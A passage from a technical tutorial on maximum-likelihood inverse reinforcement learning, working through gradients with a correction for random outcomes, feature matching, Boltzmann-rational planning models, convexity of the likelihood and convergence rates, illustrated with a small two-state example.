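| Success | 1 | −0.225 | −0.2 | −0.425 |
| Failure | 0 | −1.225 | +0.8 | −0.425 |

Without the correction, the gradient would depend on an event that happened after the agent's last choice.

If the dynamics are deterministic, each action can lead to only one next state, so every bracket is zero. For stochastic dynamics, the correction is zero on average. For example, ten runs that end with a move from A should include about eight successes and two failures, and 8 × (−0.2) + 2 × 0.8 = 0. The average correction for this last move over n runs is typically about 0.4/√n in size, or 0.04 for a hundred runs. With a few demonstrations, it can be as large as the rest of the gradient.

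Shah and colleagues needed the exact formula because they were inferring a reward from a single observed state, which involves summing over every hidden path that could have led there. The formula is applied to each path as if it were one complete demonstration, so random outcomes are not averaged out first.

### Feature matching drops the correction

Without the correction, the average gradient over the demonstrations is the average observed feature count minus F(s0). It is zero when the two are equal, a condition called feature matching. Shah and colleagues point out that Ziebart and colleagues stated their 2010 gradient in terms of the demonstrator's true feature expectations, but in practice used averages over the recorded runs. Ziebart's version also averages F over the distribution of starting states, while the exact gradient uses the starting state of each recorded run.

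Gleave and Toyer make the same substitution explicitly. They drop the correction because transitions in the demonstrator's true distribution follow T exactly, and they note that this holds only approximately for a finite dataset. Other papers omit this caveat. For example, *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines its objective as the log-likelihood of the recorded actions and gives the simple feature difference as its gradient.

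Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how the two objectives are related. With the temperature set to 1, the negative log-likelihood of a demonstration equals

V(s0) − total observed reward + Σt [V(st+1) − Σs' T(s' | st, at) · V(s')].

Feature matching minimizes the first two terms alone. For the move-first run at θ = 1, these terms come to 2.422 − 2 = 0.422, and the bracket adds 2.313 − 2.085 = 0.228 for the lucky move. The total, 0.650, is the negative logarithm of the product of the run's two action probabilities. Differentiating the brackets and reversing the sign gives the luck correction. The brackets can make the negative log-likelihood non-convex.

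Feature matching is also a legitimate criterion, but on small samples its estimate can be very different from the maximum-likelihood estimate. For the two recorded runs, feature matching selects the softly optimal policy with an expected count of 1.5, which gives θ = 1.96. If the last move of the stay-first run had failed, the average count would have been 1 and the feature-matching estimate would have dropped to 0.41. The maximum-likelihood estimate is 1.16 in both cases.

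Feature matching has no solution when the average count exceeds 1.76, the limit for this process. With nine copies of the move-first run and one of the stay-first run, the average is 1.9, so gradient descent on the feature-matching objective would increase θ forever. The likelihood still has a peak, at about θ = 3.06, because the single opening "stay" becomes less probable as θ grows.

Luck also makes the feature-matching objective differ from the actual negative log-likelihood. At θ = 1.96, the objective is 0.80, which is the causal entropy of the fitted policy, while the negative log-likelihood of the two runs averages 1.23. The difference of 0.43 is the average of the omitted brackets.

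A discount factor introduces another discrepancy, because the ordinary log-likelihood counts every recorded action equally even if the agent discounts later rewards. Its gradient then does not simplify to a difference of discounted feature counts. To restore the simplification, Gleave and Toyer multiply the log-probability of the action at time t by γ^t. They note that the resulting "discounted likelihood" is not a normalized probability distribution. It gives late actions less weight than a true maximum-likelihood fit would.

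In the older model of whole trajectories, the feature difference is the exact gradient even for stochastic dynamics. That model's log-likelihood is the total observed reward minus log Z, plus a constant, and the slope of log Z is the expected feature count under the model. The gradient needs no correction because the model treats a lucky outcome as partly the agent's choice. Its best fit to the two runs is θ = 1.30, which differs from 1.16 because the model makes a different assumption about the demonstrator, not because of approximation error.

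### Rewards that are not linear in θ

The derivation used linearity only to replace the gradient of the reward with f(s). For a general reward function r(s; θ), such as a neural network, ∇r(s; θ) replaces f(s) everywhere. F then becomes the expected sum of reward gradients, and the correction for luck keeps the same form. For example, if the reward for B were θ² instead of θ, the reward and the policy at θ = 1 would be unchanged, but the slope of the reward would be 2, so the gradient for the move-first run would be 2 × 0.539 = 1.078.

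Gleave and Toyer note that the original maximum-entropy justification does not hold for non-linear rewards, because the model no longer matches a fixed set of features. The likelihood is still well defined, and they report that the method appears to work well in practice. Sanghvi and colleagues point out that the quantity to match now changes during the fit, because the reward gradients at the recorded states depend on θ.

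Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to compute the gradient when the reward function is a neural network. For each state, their algorithm takes how often the demonstrator visited it and subtracts how often the current policy is expected to visit it. Back-propagation, the standard procedure for differentiating a network, then uses these differences as the error signal to compute the gradient for every weight.

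The same scheme gives the exact gradient if the error signal is corrected. For the move-first run at θ = 1, the observed visits to B exceed the expected visits by 0.775, and the correction for luck reduces this error to 0.539. The error for A is −0.539 because all runs have the same length, so any extra time in B is time not spent in A. A network that assigns rewards to both states therefore receives an error signal of 0.539 at B and −0.539 at A.

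This arrangement matters for large networks because storing F for every state would take one number per state for each network weight, which is impractical with a million weights. The error signal needs only one number per state and time step, and a single forward pass computes it. The pass starts with −1 at the starting state. After each recorded action, it adds the probabilities of the possible next states and subtracts 1 at the state that occurred. It carries these amounts forward with the policy and the transition model, and finally adds the recorded visits. Automatic differentiation software does equivalent work when it differentiates the log-likelihood directly.

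### The algorithm and its cost

For a finite horizon and a linear reward, the complete method is short. Choose an initial θ and repeat the following steps:

1. **Compute the policy.** Run the backward pass for the soft values and action probabilities at the current θ. This is the planning step.
2. **Compute the expected feature counts.** Work backwards again, using the action probabilities from step 1, to get F for every state and time step.
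3. **Sum over the data.** For each recorded decision, add f(s) + Σs' T(s' | s, a) · Fnext(s') − F(s). The total is the gradient of the log-likelihood.
4. **Update θ.** Add the gradient multiplied by a step size. This is gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood. Stop when the gradient is close to zero.

Zeng and colleagues describe this structure as a two-level problem. The upper level maximizes the likelihood over θ, and the lower level finds the optimal policy for a given θ. Every change to θ, however small, requires solving the lower level again.

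The planning step takes most of the computation. Let T be the number of decisions, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Computing Q for each of the T · |S| · |A| combinations of time, state and action requires a sum over up to |S| next states, so the total is of order T · |S|² · |A|. The second backward pass takes about as much computation if there are only a few features. With 100 decisions, 1,000 states and 4 actions, each pass takes about 400 million multiplications. In many problems, an action can lead to only a few states. If each action can lead to at most five, the same pass takes about 2 million multiplications.

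The number of demonstrations has little effect on the computation needed for each gradient, because it affects only step 3, which looks up a few numbers for each recorded decision. One can even count in advance how often each combination of time, state and action occurs in the data and reuse these counts at every iteration. Doubling the number of states, however, can quadruple the computation for each gradient.

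Sanghvi and colleagues measured the effect in 2021 on grid worlds with a neural-network reward. They used the feature-difference gradient, which requires a planning step and a second dynamic program for the expected visits at every update. Training took 472 seconds on a 32 × 32 grid and 10,699 seconds on a 64 × 64 grid. Quadrupling the number of states made training about 23 times slower, compared with the 16 times expected from |S|² alone. The absolute times depend on the hardware and the number of updates each fit needed.

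The trajectory-level model takes a comparable amount of computation but has been harder to compute correctly. Snoswell and colleagues found that the published algorithms, which most existing implementations followed, computed its expected feature counts only approximately. The original authors confirmed this. Snoswell and colleagues developed an exact algorithm that combines a forward and a backward pass over the states. When demonstrations differ in length, its basic version takes time proportional to the square of the longest length, and padding the shorter demonstrations reduces this to time proportional to the longest length. In their experiments, exact gradients improved the learned rewards.

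### Fitting the two demonstrations

Start the algorithm at θ = 0, where the agent flips a fair coin at each decision. The move-first run has a gradient of 0.94 and the stay-first run has one of −0.04, which sum to 0.90. With a step size of 1, the next guess is therefore 0.90:

| Iteration | θ | Gradient, move-first run | Gradient, stay-first run | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.940 | −0.040 | 0.900 |
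| 1 | 0.900 | 0.576 | −0.389 | 0.187 |
| 2 | 1.087 | 0.508 | −0.455 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 1.139 | 0.489 | −0.473 | 0.016 |

The next guess for θ is 1.155, and the guesses converge to about 1.163, where the two runs' contributions to the gradient cancel. Under the fitted policy, the probability of moving out of A is 0.74 at the first decision and 0.72 at the second, and the probability of staying in B is 0.76.

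This policy has an expected count of 1.28, below the observed average of 1.5. Under the fitted model, the difference of 0.22 is the average luck in the two runs. Both recorded moves out of A succeeded, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Feature matching attributes the whole count of 1.5 to the agent's preferences and so arrives at 1.96.

The four recorded actions have a joint probability of 0.104 at θ = 1.16 and 0.086 at θ = 1.96, so the likelihood is only slightly higher at 1.16. Two demonstrations are far too few to determine θ precisely, whichever gradient one uses.

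## What if the policy is a softmax over ordinary optimal values?

The softly optimal agent allows for its own randomness when it plans. A simpler model softens only the final choice. The agent computes ordinary optimal values, using the true maximum over actions, and then picks each action with probability

π(a | s) = exp(b · Q*(s, a)) / Σa' exp(b · Q*(s, a')).

Q*(s, a) is the reward for being in s plus the expected value of acting optimally after a, and b is the inverse temperature, 1/λ. Many papers call an agent that follows the softmax on the right "Boltzmann-rational". *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) used this softmax as the likelihood to infer a probability distribution over rewards. This likelihood describes the inconsistent agent that Rust objected to.

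### One state, three ways of planning

Take state A at the first decision, with θ = 1 and b = 1. To compare "stay" with "move", the agent needs a value for being in A or B one step later. The table shows three ways to compute it:

| Value of the next state | A | B | Q of "stay" | Q of "move" | Probability of "move" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.76 | 0.723 |
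| Average under the agent's own policy | 0.552 | 1.731 | 0.552 | 1.495 | 0.720 |
| Log-sum-exp (softly optimal) | 1.171 | 2.313 | 1.171 | 2.085 | 0.714 |

The agent that plans with the maximum assigns B a value of 2, as if it were certain to stay there. But it will leave B 27 percent of the time, so it will collect only 1.731 on average. The averaging agent accounts for these mistakes, and the softly optimal agent also adds the entropy bonus.

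The effect is small over two decisions. The best fits to the two recorded runs are θ = 1.13 with the maximum, 1.11 with the average and 1.16 with the log-sum-exp. The models can differ more when some states offer more actions than others. Suppose an agent must enter one of two rooms. The left room has one exit, worth 0, and the right room has two, worth 0 and −1. An agent that plans with the maximum values the rooms equally, so it enters the right one half the time. The averaging agent expects to take the bad exit sometimes, so it enters the right room with probability 0.43. The softly optimal agent enters it with probability 0.58, because an extra exit means more entropy or, in the economists' account, another chance of a good private shock. An observer who sees the right room chosen 55 percent of the time would therefore infer some extra reward there under the maximum or averaging model,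 but not under the softly optimal one.

### The gradient where two actions tie

For a softmax over Q*, the gradient of one recorded decision is

∇log π(a | s) = b · [∇Q*(s, a) − Σa' π(a' | s) · ∇Q*(s, a')].

∇Q* can be undefined where the best action changes, because the maximum over actions can have a kink there. In the two-state process, the optimal value of staying in A at the first decision is the larger of 0 and 0.8θ. Its slope is 0 for negative θ and 0.8 for positive θ, and is undefined at θ = 0, where the actions tie. At the same point, the slope of the log-likelihood of the move-first run jumps from 0.90 to 0.98.

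Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, showed that such points are rare. If the reward changes at a bounded rate with θ, so does Q*, and a function of this kind has a gradient everywhere except on a set of measure zero. Elsewhere the gradient is the solution φ of a fixed-point equation:

φ(s, a) = f(s) + γ Σs' T(s' | s, a) Σa' π*(a' | s') · φ(s', a'),

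where π* is any policy that always takes a best action. This is the recursion for expected feature counts again, but for an agent that acts optimally after a. At θ = 1, φ is 0.8 for "stay" in A at the first decision and 1.76 for "move".

At a tie, different choices of π* give different solutions. Each solution is a sub-gradient of Q*, meaning the slope of a line that touches the curve from below. For "stay" at θ = 0, any number from 0 to 0.8 is a sub-gradient. If two actions tie for every θ, such as going through either of two doors into the same room, the tie causes no problem because both actions have the same gradient.

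Neu and Szepesvári used this gradient to minimize a squared policy error instead of the negative log-likelihood:

J(θ) = Σs μ(s) Σa [π(a | s) − π̂(a | s)]².

Here μ(s) is the share of recorded time steps spent in s, and π̂ is the frequency of each action there. The gradient of π(a | s) is π(a | s) times the gradient of its logarithm, so φ is enough to compute it. For the two recorded runs, the squared error is lowest at θ = 1.15, close to the maximum-likelihood value of 1.13. However, an action with a probability near zero under the model adds at most 1 to its term of the squared error, while its negative log-probability has no upper limit.

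A plain step, θ ← θ − α∇J, depends on the units of the features. Neu and Szepesvári therefore also tried the natural gradient, which measures the length of a step by how much it changes the policy. If H is the matrix of derivatives of all action probabilities with respect to θ, the update is

θ ← θ − α (HᵀH)⁺ ∇J,

where ⁺ marks a generalized inverse, which exists even if several values of θ give the same policy.

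They tested the method on 10 × 10 grids where moves succeeded 70 percent of the time, using ten optimal runs of 100 steps as data and measuring the squared policy error. With the original five features, plain gradients had a mean error of 0.0011, natural gradients 0.0051, and Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm 0.0473. After they added random noise to the features, the errors were 0.138, 0.016 and 0.247 respectively. The natural gradient thus helped when the features were wrong, as they usually are outside a simulation.

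### Likelihood against squared error

Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the softmax over Q* but maximized the likelihood. They showed that, apart from a constant factor, the log-likelihood is

Σs μ(s) Σa π̂(a | s) · log π(a | s),

so it compares the same two policies as the squared error, with the same weights on states.

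They computed ∇Q* in three ways. One iterated the fixed-point equation until it converged, and another stopped after a single step. The third held the optimal policy fixed and solved a system of linear equations:

∇Q*a = fa + γ Ta (I − γ Tπ*)⁻¹ fπ*,

where Ta and Tπ* are the transition matrices for action a and for the optimal policy. Ratia and colleagues present this as an approximation that ignores how the policy depends on θ. But the fixed-point equation also holds π* fixed, so both have the same solution.

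The hardest test was a sailing problem with a changing wind, in which the true reward put a weight of −100,000 on sailing straight into the wind. Each method used 5,120 expert runs and 100 iterations, and the results are averages over ten repetitions. The other methods were Neu and Szepesvári's squared error ("policy matching") and MWAL, which uses feature expectations. The expert's accumulated reward was −11.76.

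| Method | Reward, full iteration | Reward, linear system | Reward, one step | States where the action matched the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −11.76 | −11.76 | −11.76 | 94–95% |
| Policy matching | −1,630 | −2,035 | −416 | 91–94% |
| MWAL | −15,440 | −395 | −16,814 | 84–86% |

Policy matching agreed with the expert in almost as many states as maximum likelihood did, but it earned far less reward. Most of the shortfall came from a few wrong actions against the wind, so policy similarity alone can be a misleading score. MWAL's large improvement with the linear system can't come from a better formula, since the solution is the same, and Ratia and colleagues had no explanation for it.

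For maximum likelihood, the full iteration took 332 seconds, the linear system 53 and the single step 35, with no loss of reward. The differences between methods were smaller on two grid worlds. In one, the agent had to walk along a narrow passage beside a pit. Maximum likelihood earned 0.987 there, compared with the expert's 0.996, and the other methods earned more than 0.95 with the full derivative. In the other, a path-following task, all three came close to the expert.

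### MLIRL and the Boltzmann-weighted backup

Another way to avoid the kink is to replace the maximum in the planning step. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, did this in an algorithm they named Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning, or MLIRL. It uses the averaging rule from the middle row of the first table:

V(s) = Σa π(a | s) · Q(s, a), with π(a | s) proportional to exp(b · Q(s, a)),

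Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σs' T(s' | s, a) · V(s').

The update is ordinary gradient ascent on the log-likelihood, θ ← θ + α∇L. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the first author's thesis, gives the derivatives of Q, π and V for each round of planning. Combined, they amount to

∇V(s) = Σa π(a | s) · [1 + b(Q(s, a) − V(s))] · ∇Q(s, a).

The extra term in brackets appears because raising an action's value also makes the agent choose it more often. For a bad action, the loss from choosing it more often can outweigh the gain from its higher value. In state A at the second decision, with θ = 3 and b = 1, the weight on ∇Q for "stay" is −0.10, so slightly raising the value of "stay" would slightly lower the value of A.

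Negative weights also undermine convergence. With the maximum or the log-sum-exp, two guesses for Q move closer in every round, but the averaging rule can push them apart. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues left open whether planning converges over an infinite horizon, and ran 100 rounds. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) answered the question with a two-state process in which the equations have two solutions for γ = 0.98 and b = 16.55. The same θ then corresponds to two policies, and the likelihood depends on the initial guess for Q.

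They proposed mellowmax as a replacement, which is the logarithm of the average of exp(ωQ), divided by ω. If every state has the same number of actions, mellowmax differs from the log-sum-exp with the same scale only by a constant. It always converges to a single solution. The averaging rule can still work in practice. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) reports that replacing the maximum with the averaging rule improved the test scores of deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that learn action values.

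Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compared seven methods on a 16 × 16 grid divided into 16 regions, each with its own reward weight. Moves had a 30 percent chance of going in a random direction, and each expert run lasted 60 steps. MLIRL earned the highest average reward when given 30 or more runs. Vroman's thesis repeats the test with b = 0.75 instead of 0.5, and MLIRL and policy matching did best. Maximum causal entropy, which assumes a softly optimal demonstrator, gave its highest weight to the wrong region. But Vroman ran it for only 100 iterations, compared with 1,000 for the other methods, so the result is weak evidence about which model of the demonstrator is better.

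On a smaller 8 × 8 grid, MLIRL approached optimal performance as the number of runs grew. It took 40 seconds, while a variant that fits the reward in a separate regression step took 120. Vroman also built a ten-state process that rewards only states that are both red and striped. In that process, no weighted sum of "red" and "striped" makes the right action best, and MLIRL did worse than choosing at random. A learner that used the same gradient with a decision tree for the reward came to act optimally, so the failure came from the linear reward rather than the likelihood.

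### Bellman Gradient Iteration

Li, Sui and Burdick (2017), in *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept b for the final choice and introduced a second number, k, for planning. They offer two smooth substitutes for the maximum:

V(s) = (1/k) · log Σa exp(k · Q(s, a)), or V(s) = (Σa Q(s, a)^k)^(1/k).

Both approach the maximum as k grows. For B at the second decision, where the action values are 2 and 1, k = 10 gives 2.000005 with the log-sum-exp and 2.0002 with the other formula, called the p-norm. The gradient of V is a weighted sum of the gradients of Q, with these weights:

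- **Log-sum-exp:** exp(k · Q(s, a)) / Σa' exp(k · Q(s, a'))
- **p-norm:** (Q(s, a) / V(s))^(k − 1)

The algorithm alternates this sum with the earlier recursion for ∇Q, discounted by γ, until the gradients settle, then takes a step uphill on the log-likelihood. (Li and colleagues attach the reward to the next state, which changes only where the features enter the recursion.)

With the log-sum-exp, k = b gives exactly the softly optimal policy, and letting k grow without limit gives the softmax over Q*, so values of k above b give policies between the two. The p-norm is less natural because it needs positive values and because adding a constant to every reward changes its error. With k = 2, it exceeds the maximum by 0.24 for values of 2 and 1, but by 4.28 for values of 12 and 11.

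Li and colleagues tested their method on 5 × 5 grids with 25 to 250 recorded runs, scoring each learned reward by its correlation with the true one. They started their own method from 100 random guesses and kept the fit with the highest likelihood. When the true reward was linear in the features, only a neural-network version of maximum entropy occasionally did better. When the true reward was non-linear, the neural-network version did best and their linear method came second. One gradient step with the log-sum-exp took 0.004 seconds for 25 states, 54 seconds for 1,600 and almost two hours for 14,400.

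### Which model recent work uses

Both models are still in use. Bayesian papers mostly keep the softmax over Q*. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) use it to decide which demonstration to request next.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it too, but avoid differentiating Q* with respect to the reward. They learn a distribution over Q* directly and recover the reward from

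r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σs' T(s' | s, a) · maxa' Q*(s', a').

This takes one step, while going from a reward to Q* requires solving the whole planning problem. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer wrote that Bayesian methods had worked only in relatively simple environments. Bajgar and colleagues have since trained their Bayesian method on raw pixels, including those from two Atari games.

Recent maximum-likelihood work, including Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's and *BiCQL-ML* (2025), tends to assume a softly optimal demonstrator. A model's name does not reliably indicate which likelihood a paper fits, so the reader has to check the planning equation. For example, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) calls its expert "Boltzmann-rational" but computes Q by soft value iteration.

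## Does gradient descent find the best fit?

Gradient descent moves downhill, so it can settle in a local minimum that is not the global minimum. This cannot happen if the function is convex, because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Whether the negative log-likelihood is convex depends on the form of the reward and on whether the dynamics are deterministic.

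### Linear rewards and deterministic dynamics

With deterministic dynamics, the negative log-likelihood of a demonstration is the soft value of the starting state minus the observed reward. The observed reward is a straight line in θ, so all the curvature comes from the soft value:

V(s0) = log Στ exp(θ · c(τ)).

Here the sum runs over all trajectories τ from s0, and c(τ) is the feature count of τ.

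The first derivative of V(s0) is the expected feature count. The second derivative is the variance of the count, which equals the average of c(τ)² minus the square of the average of c(τ). A variance is never negative, so V(s0) is convex. With several features, the second derivative is the covariance matrix of the counts, and the curvature in any direction is the variance of a weighted sum of counts.

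Suppose that "move" from A always succeeded in the two-state process. The four possible trajectories would then have counts 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the sum of exponentials would be 1 + 2 exp θ + exp 2θ, or (1 + exp θ)². The two recorded runs have counts 2 and 1, which makes their joint negative log-likelihood

4 log(1 + exp θ) − 3θ.

A coin that lands heads three times in four tosses gives the same function, with p = exp θ / (1 + exp θ). Its curvature is 4p(1 − p), which is positive for every θ, and its only minimum is at p = 0.75, or θ = 1.10. Gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to this minimum from any starting point.

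### What changes when outcomes are random

For stochastic dynamics, the feature-matching objective is the soft value minus the observed reward, and it remains convex. For a fixed policy, expected reward plus entropy is a linear function of θ plus a constant. The soft value is the maximum of these functions over all policies, which makes it convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call the method min-max inverse reinforcement learning because it minimizes, over rewards, a maximum over policies.

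The variance of the feature count comes partly from the agent's choices and partly from random outcomes. Only the part from choices contributes to the curvature of the objective. In the two-state process at θ = 1, the variance is 0.559, of which 0.353 comes from choices and 0.206 from random outcomes, so the curvature is 0.353.

Their equivalence theorem shows that, at temperature 1, this objective equals the negative log-likelihood in expectation over the demonstrator's trajectories, whether or not the demonstrator is softly optimal. On a finite set of demonstrations, the two are still equal if the dynamics are deterministic, provided that V is averaged over the recorded starting states when the starting state is random. If the dynamics are random, the negative log-likelihood also contains the extra term for luck at every recorded transition. This term is a difference between two convex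 functions of θ, so it can curve either way.

In the two-state process, the extra term is too weak to make any possible run's negative log-likelihood non-convex, so θ = 1.16 is the best fit to the two demonstrations.

### A process where the likelihood is not convex

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use another small process to prove that convexity can fail. The agent starts in state x and makes two decisions. At the first, action a always leads to state y, while action b leads to x or y with equal probability. Only the second decision earns a reward, which is θx for action a in state x, θy for action a in state y, and zero for action b in either state. The data consist of a single run in which the agent chose b, arrived in y, and chose a.

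The table gives both objectives at two parameter settings and at the point halfway between them:

| θx | θy | Feature-matching objective | Extra term for luck | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| −4 | 2 | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The negative log-likelihood is higher at the halfway point than at either end, so it is not convex. The feature-matching objective is lower there.

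A non-convex negative log-likelihood doesn't necessarily trap gradient descent. In this process, raising θx always lowers the negative log-likelihood, because a more valuable x makes choosing b first more sensible. So there is no local minimum to get stuck in as long as θx and θy can vary freely.

Gradient descent can get stuck at a poor fit if the form of the reward links the two numbers. Suppose we know that θx = 3θy − 10, a line through all three points in the table. Starting from θy = 2, gradient descent settles near θy = 1.1, where the two recorded actions have a joint probability of 0.25. Starting from θy = 4, it increases θy without limit and the probability approaches 1. Because the result depends on the starting point, it is sensible to run the descent from several.

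More data makes such traps less likely. With n demonstrations, the average of the extra terms shrinks roughly as 1/√n, while the curvature of the feature-matching objective does not shrink. If θ is confined to a bounded region and that curvature is positive throughout it, the negative log-likelihood becomes convex there with enough demonstrations. This can take a very large number of demonstrations, because the curvature is tiny wherever large rewards make the agent's choices almost certain.

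### How quickly the error shrinks

The minimum is useful only if it is close to the right θ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error of the feature-matching estimate is of order 1/n for n demonstrations, so quadrupling n halves the typical error. They weight the error by the curvature of the objective, so mistakes in θ that hardly affect behaviour count for little.

The loss in predictive accuracy also shrinks as 1/n. This loss is how much less log-probability the fitted policy assigns to the demonstrator's trajectories than the best policy in the model does. Earlier guarantees for it shrank only as 1/√n. With a hundred times as much data, the older bound falls by a factor of 10 and the new one by a factor of 100. The bound improves because the objective is close to a parabola near its minimum, so an error of order 1/√n in θ reduces accuracy by only order 1/n. To make this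 precise, the proof shows that the curvature can't change abruptly as θ changes.

The theorem requires independent demonstrations, a reward that is linear in bounded features, and parameters within a ball of known radius. The curvature at the best θ must be positive in every direction, which excludes directions of θ that no data can determine. The number of demonstrations must exceed a threshold that grows as the smallest curvature falls. The data need not cover every state. The demonstrator need not be softly optimal, and if it isn't, the estimate approaches the θ whose policy best predicts the demonstrator.

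A lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate when the dynamics are deterministic and the demonstrator is softly optimal. For any estimator, every neighbourhood of θ, however small, contains a true value at which the squared error is at least c · d/n with probability at least one half, where d is the number of parameters and c is a constant. The proof places at least 8^d candidate values so close together that n demonstrations cannot reliably tell them apart. An estimator more accurate than the spacing would identify the true candidate, which is a contradiction. The proof gives a c of only about 0.00014, so the bound establishes how the error scales with d and n but gives little indication of its actual size.

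For stochastic dynamics, feature matching is less accurate than maximum likelihood because luck adds noise to the observed counts. With a true θ of 1 in the two-state process, the large-sample formulas give these typical errors:

| Demonstrations | Maximum likelihood | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 400 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Feature matching needs about 58 percent more demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. This figure comes from dividing the total variance of the count by the part due to choices, 0.559 / 0.353 = 1.58.

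Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also derive a guarantee for maximum likelihood itself. It has the same 1/n rate up to a logarithmic factor and holds for any number of demonstrations, but it assumes that the optimizer has found the global minimum. The bound can become infinite if the demonstrator isn't softly optimal. They leave open whether any method is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable under stochastic dynamics, even for small tables of states and actions.

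If the demonstrator is softly optimal, a method from standard statistical theory avoids the difficulty for very large samples. It first minimizes the convex feature-matching objective, then takes a single step on the likelihood, equal to the likelihood's gradient divided by its expected curvature. As the number of demonstrations grows, the result becomes as accurate as the maximum-likelihood estimate, but with few demonstrations it can be poor. For the two recorded runs, for example, the step goes from 1.96 to 0.93, past the best fit of 1.16. Guarantees for realistic sample sizes remain an open question.

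### Neural-network rewards

When a neural network computes the reward, the objective is generally not convex in the network's weights, even when the dynamics are deterministic. The usual guarantee is then only that gradient descent approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. That point might be a poor local minimum.

*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for very wide networks. The reward network has one hidden layer of m units, and training changes only the weights that feed into this layer. If m is large, each weight needs to move only slightly from its random starting value, and for such small changes the network's output is almost linear in its weights. The problem then resembles the linear case, and for a fixed policy the objective is concave in the weights up to an error of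 order 1/√m (concave rather than convex because the objective is maximized). In the limit of infinite width, every stationary point is therefore a global optimum.

The proof also assumes that the starting state's influence fades quickly under every policy, and that the approximate planning update satisfies a condition that makes it converge. Zhang and colleagues list the need for a sufficiently wide network as a limitation. Another limitation is that their update uses the simple difference between observed and expected reward gradients. By the equivalence theorem above, the global optimum with stochastic dynamics and finite data is therefore that of the feature-matching objective, not the likelihood.

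Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots from a single expert run. The learned policies achieved a reward of 3,263 on a hopping robot, compared with the expert's 3,593, and 4,920 on a four-legged robot, compared with 5,926. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each, whereas the theorem concerns infinitely wide networks. The results show that the method can work at ordinary network sizes, but not that it found global optima.

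Kang describes a different condition, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, under which gradient descent can find a global optimum even if the objective isn't convex. The inequality requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the gap between the objective's current value and its minimum, so the gradient can be zero only at the minimum. Kang's objective for neural networks satisfies the inequality under further assumptions about the model.

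### Does every step improve the fit?

Even on a convex function, too long a step can make the fit worse. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, criticize existing methods for choosing step sizes by rules of thumb. Zeng and colleagues, for example, set the step size in advance from the planned number of iterations. The method of Zeng and colleagues converges, and with linear rewards it converges to the optimum, but individual steps may lower the likelihood.

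This criticism applies to such rules but not to gradient descent in general. If the curvature of a function never exceeds L, every gradient step with a step size below 2/L lowers the function until the gradient is zero. For the two recorded runs, the curvature of the negative log-likelihood never exceeds 0.82, so the step size of 1 used earlier was small enough. When L is unknown, one can halve the step size until the likelihood improves, although each attempt requires planning again.

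*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for very large populations of interacting agents. With linear rewards, the curvature of its feature-matching objective has an upper limit and a positive lower limit, which justifies gradient descent with a constant step size. The proof assumes that the expert's feature expectations are known exactly, so it does not account for sampling error.

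Chen and colleagues propose a different remedy. At each iteration, they hold the current policy fixed and treat the expected-return gap between the expert and this policy as a function of the reward. This simpler function has the same value and slope as the log-likelihood at the current θ (they work with expectations, where the luck term is zero). Further away, it overestimates the log-likelihood because it ignores how the agent would adapt to the new reward. They therefore subtract a penalty, C times the largest change in reward at any state and action, and prove that the result never exceeds the true log-likelihood. Maximizing this lower bound can't reduce the likelihood if planning is exact.

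With the published value of C, however, the guarantee is of no practical use. If the largest change to any reward is ε, the return gap can grow by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The penalty for that change is Cε, and C is always greater than 2/(1 − γ). The penalty for any change therefore exceeds the possible gain, so the best update is to leave the reward unchanged. For two actions, γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, C is about 1.1 billion, while the possible gain is at most 200 per unit of change.

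Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large and use a much smaller, adjustable penalty in their practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO). It measures the change in reward on sampled states and actions, and raises the penalty when the change exceeds a target range or lowers it when the change falls short. PIRO had the highest average score on eight of nine simulated robotics tasks, over five training runs per task. They compared it with several other methods, including the maximum-likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues:

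| Task | Expert | Zeng and colleagues | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 5,926 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Walking robot | 5,525 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopping robot | 3,633 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
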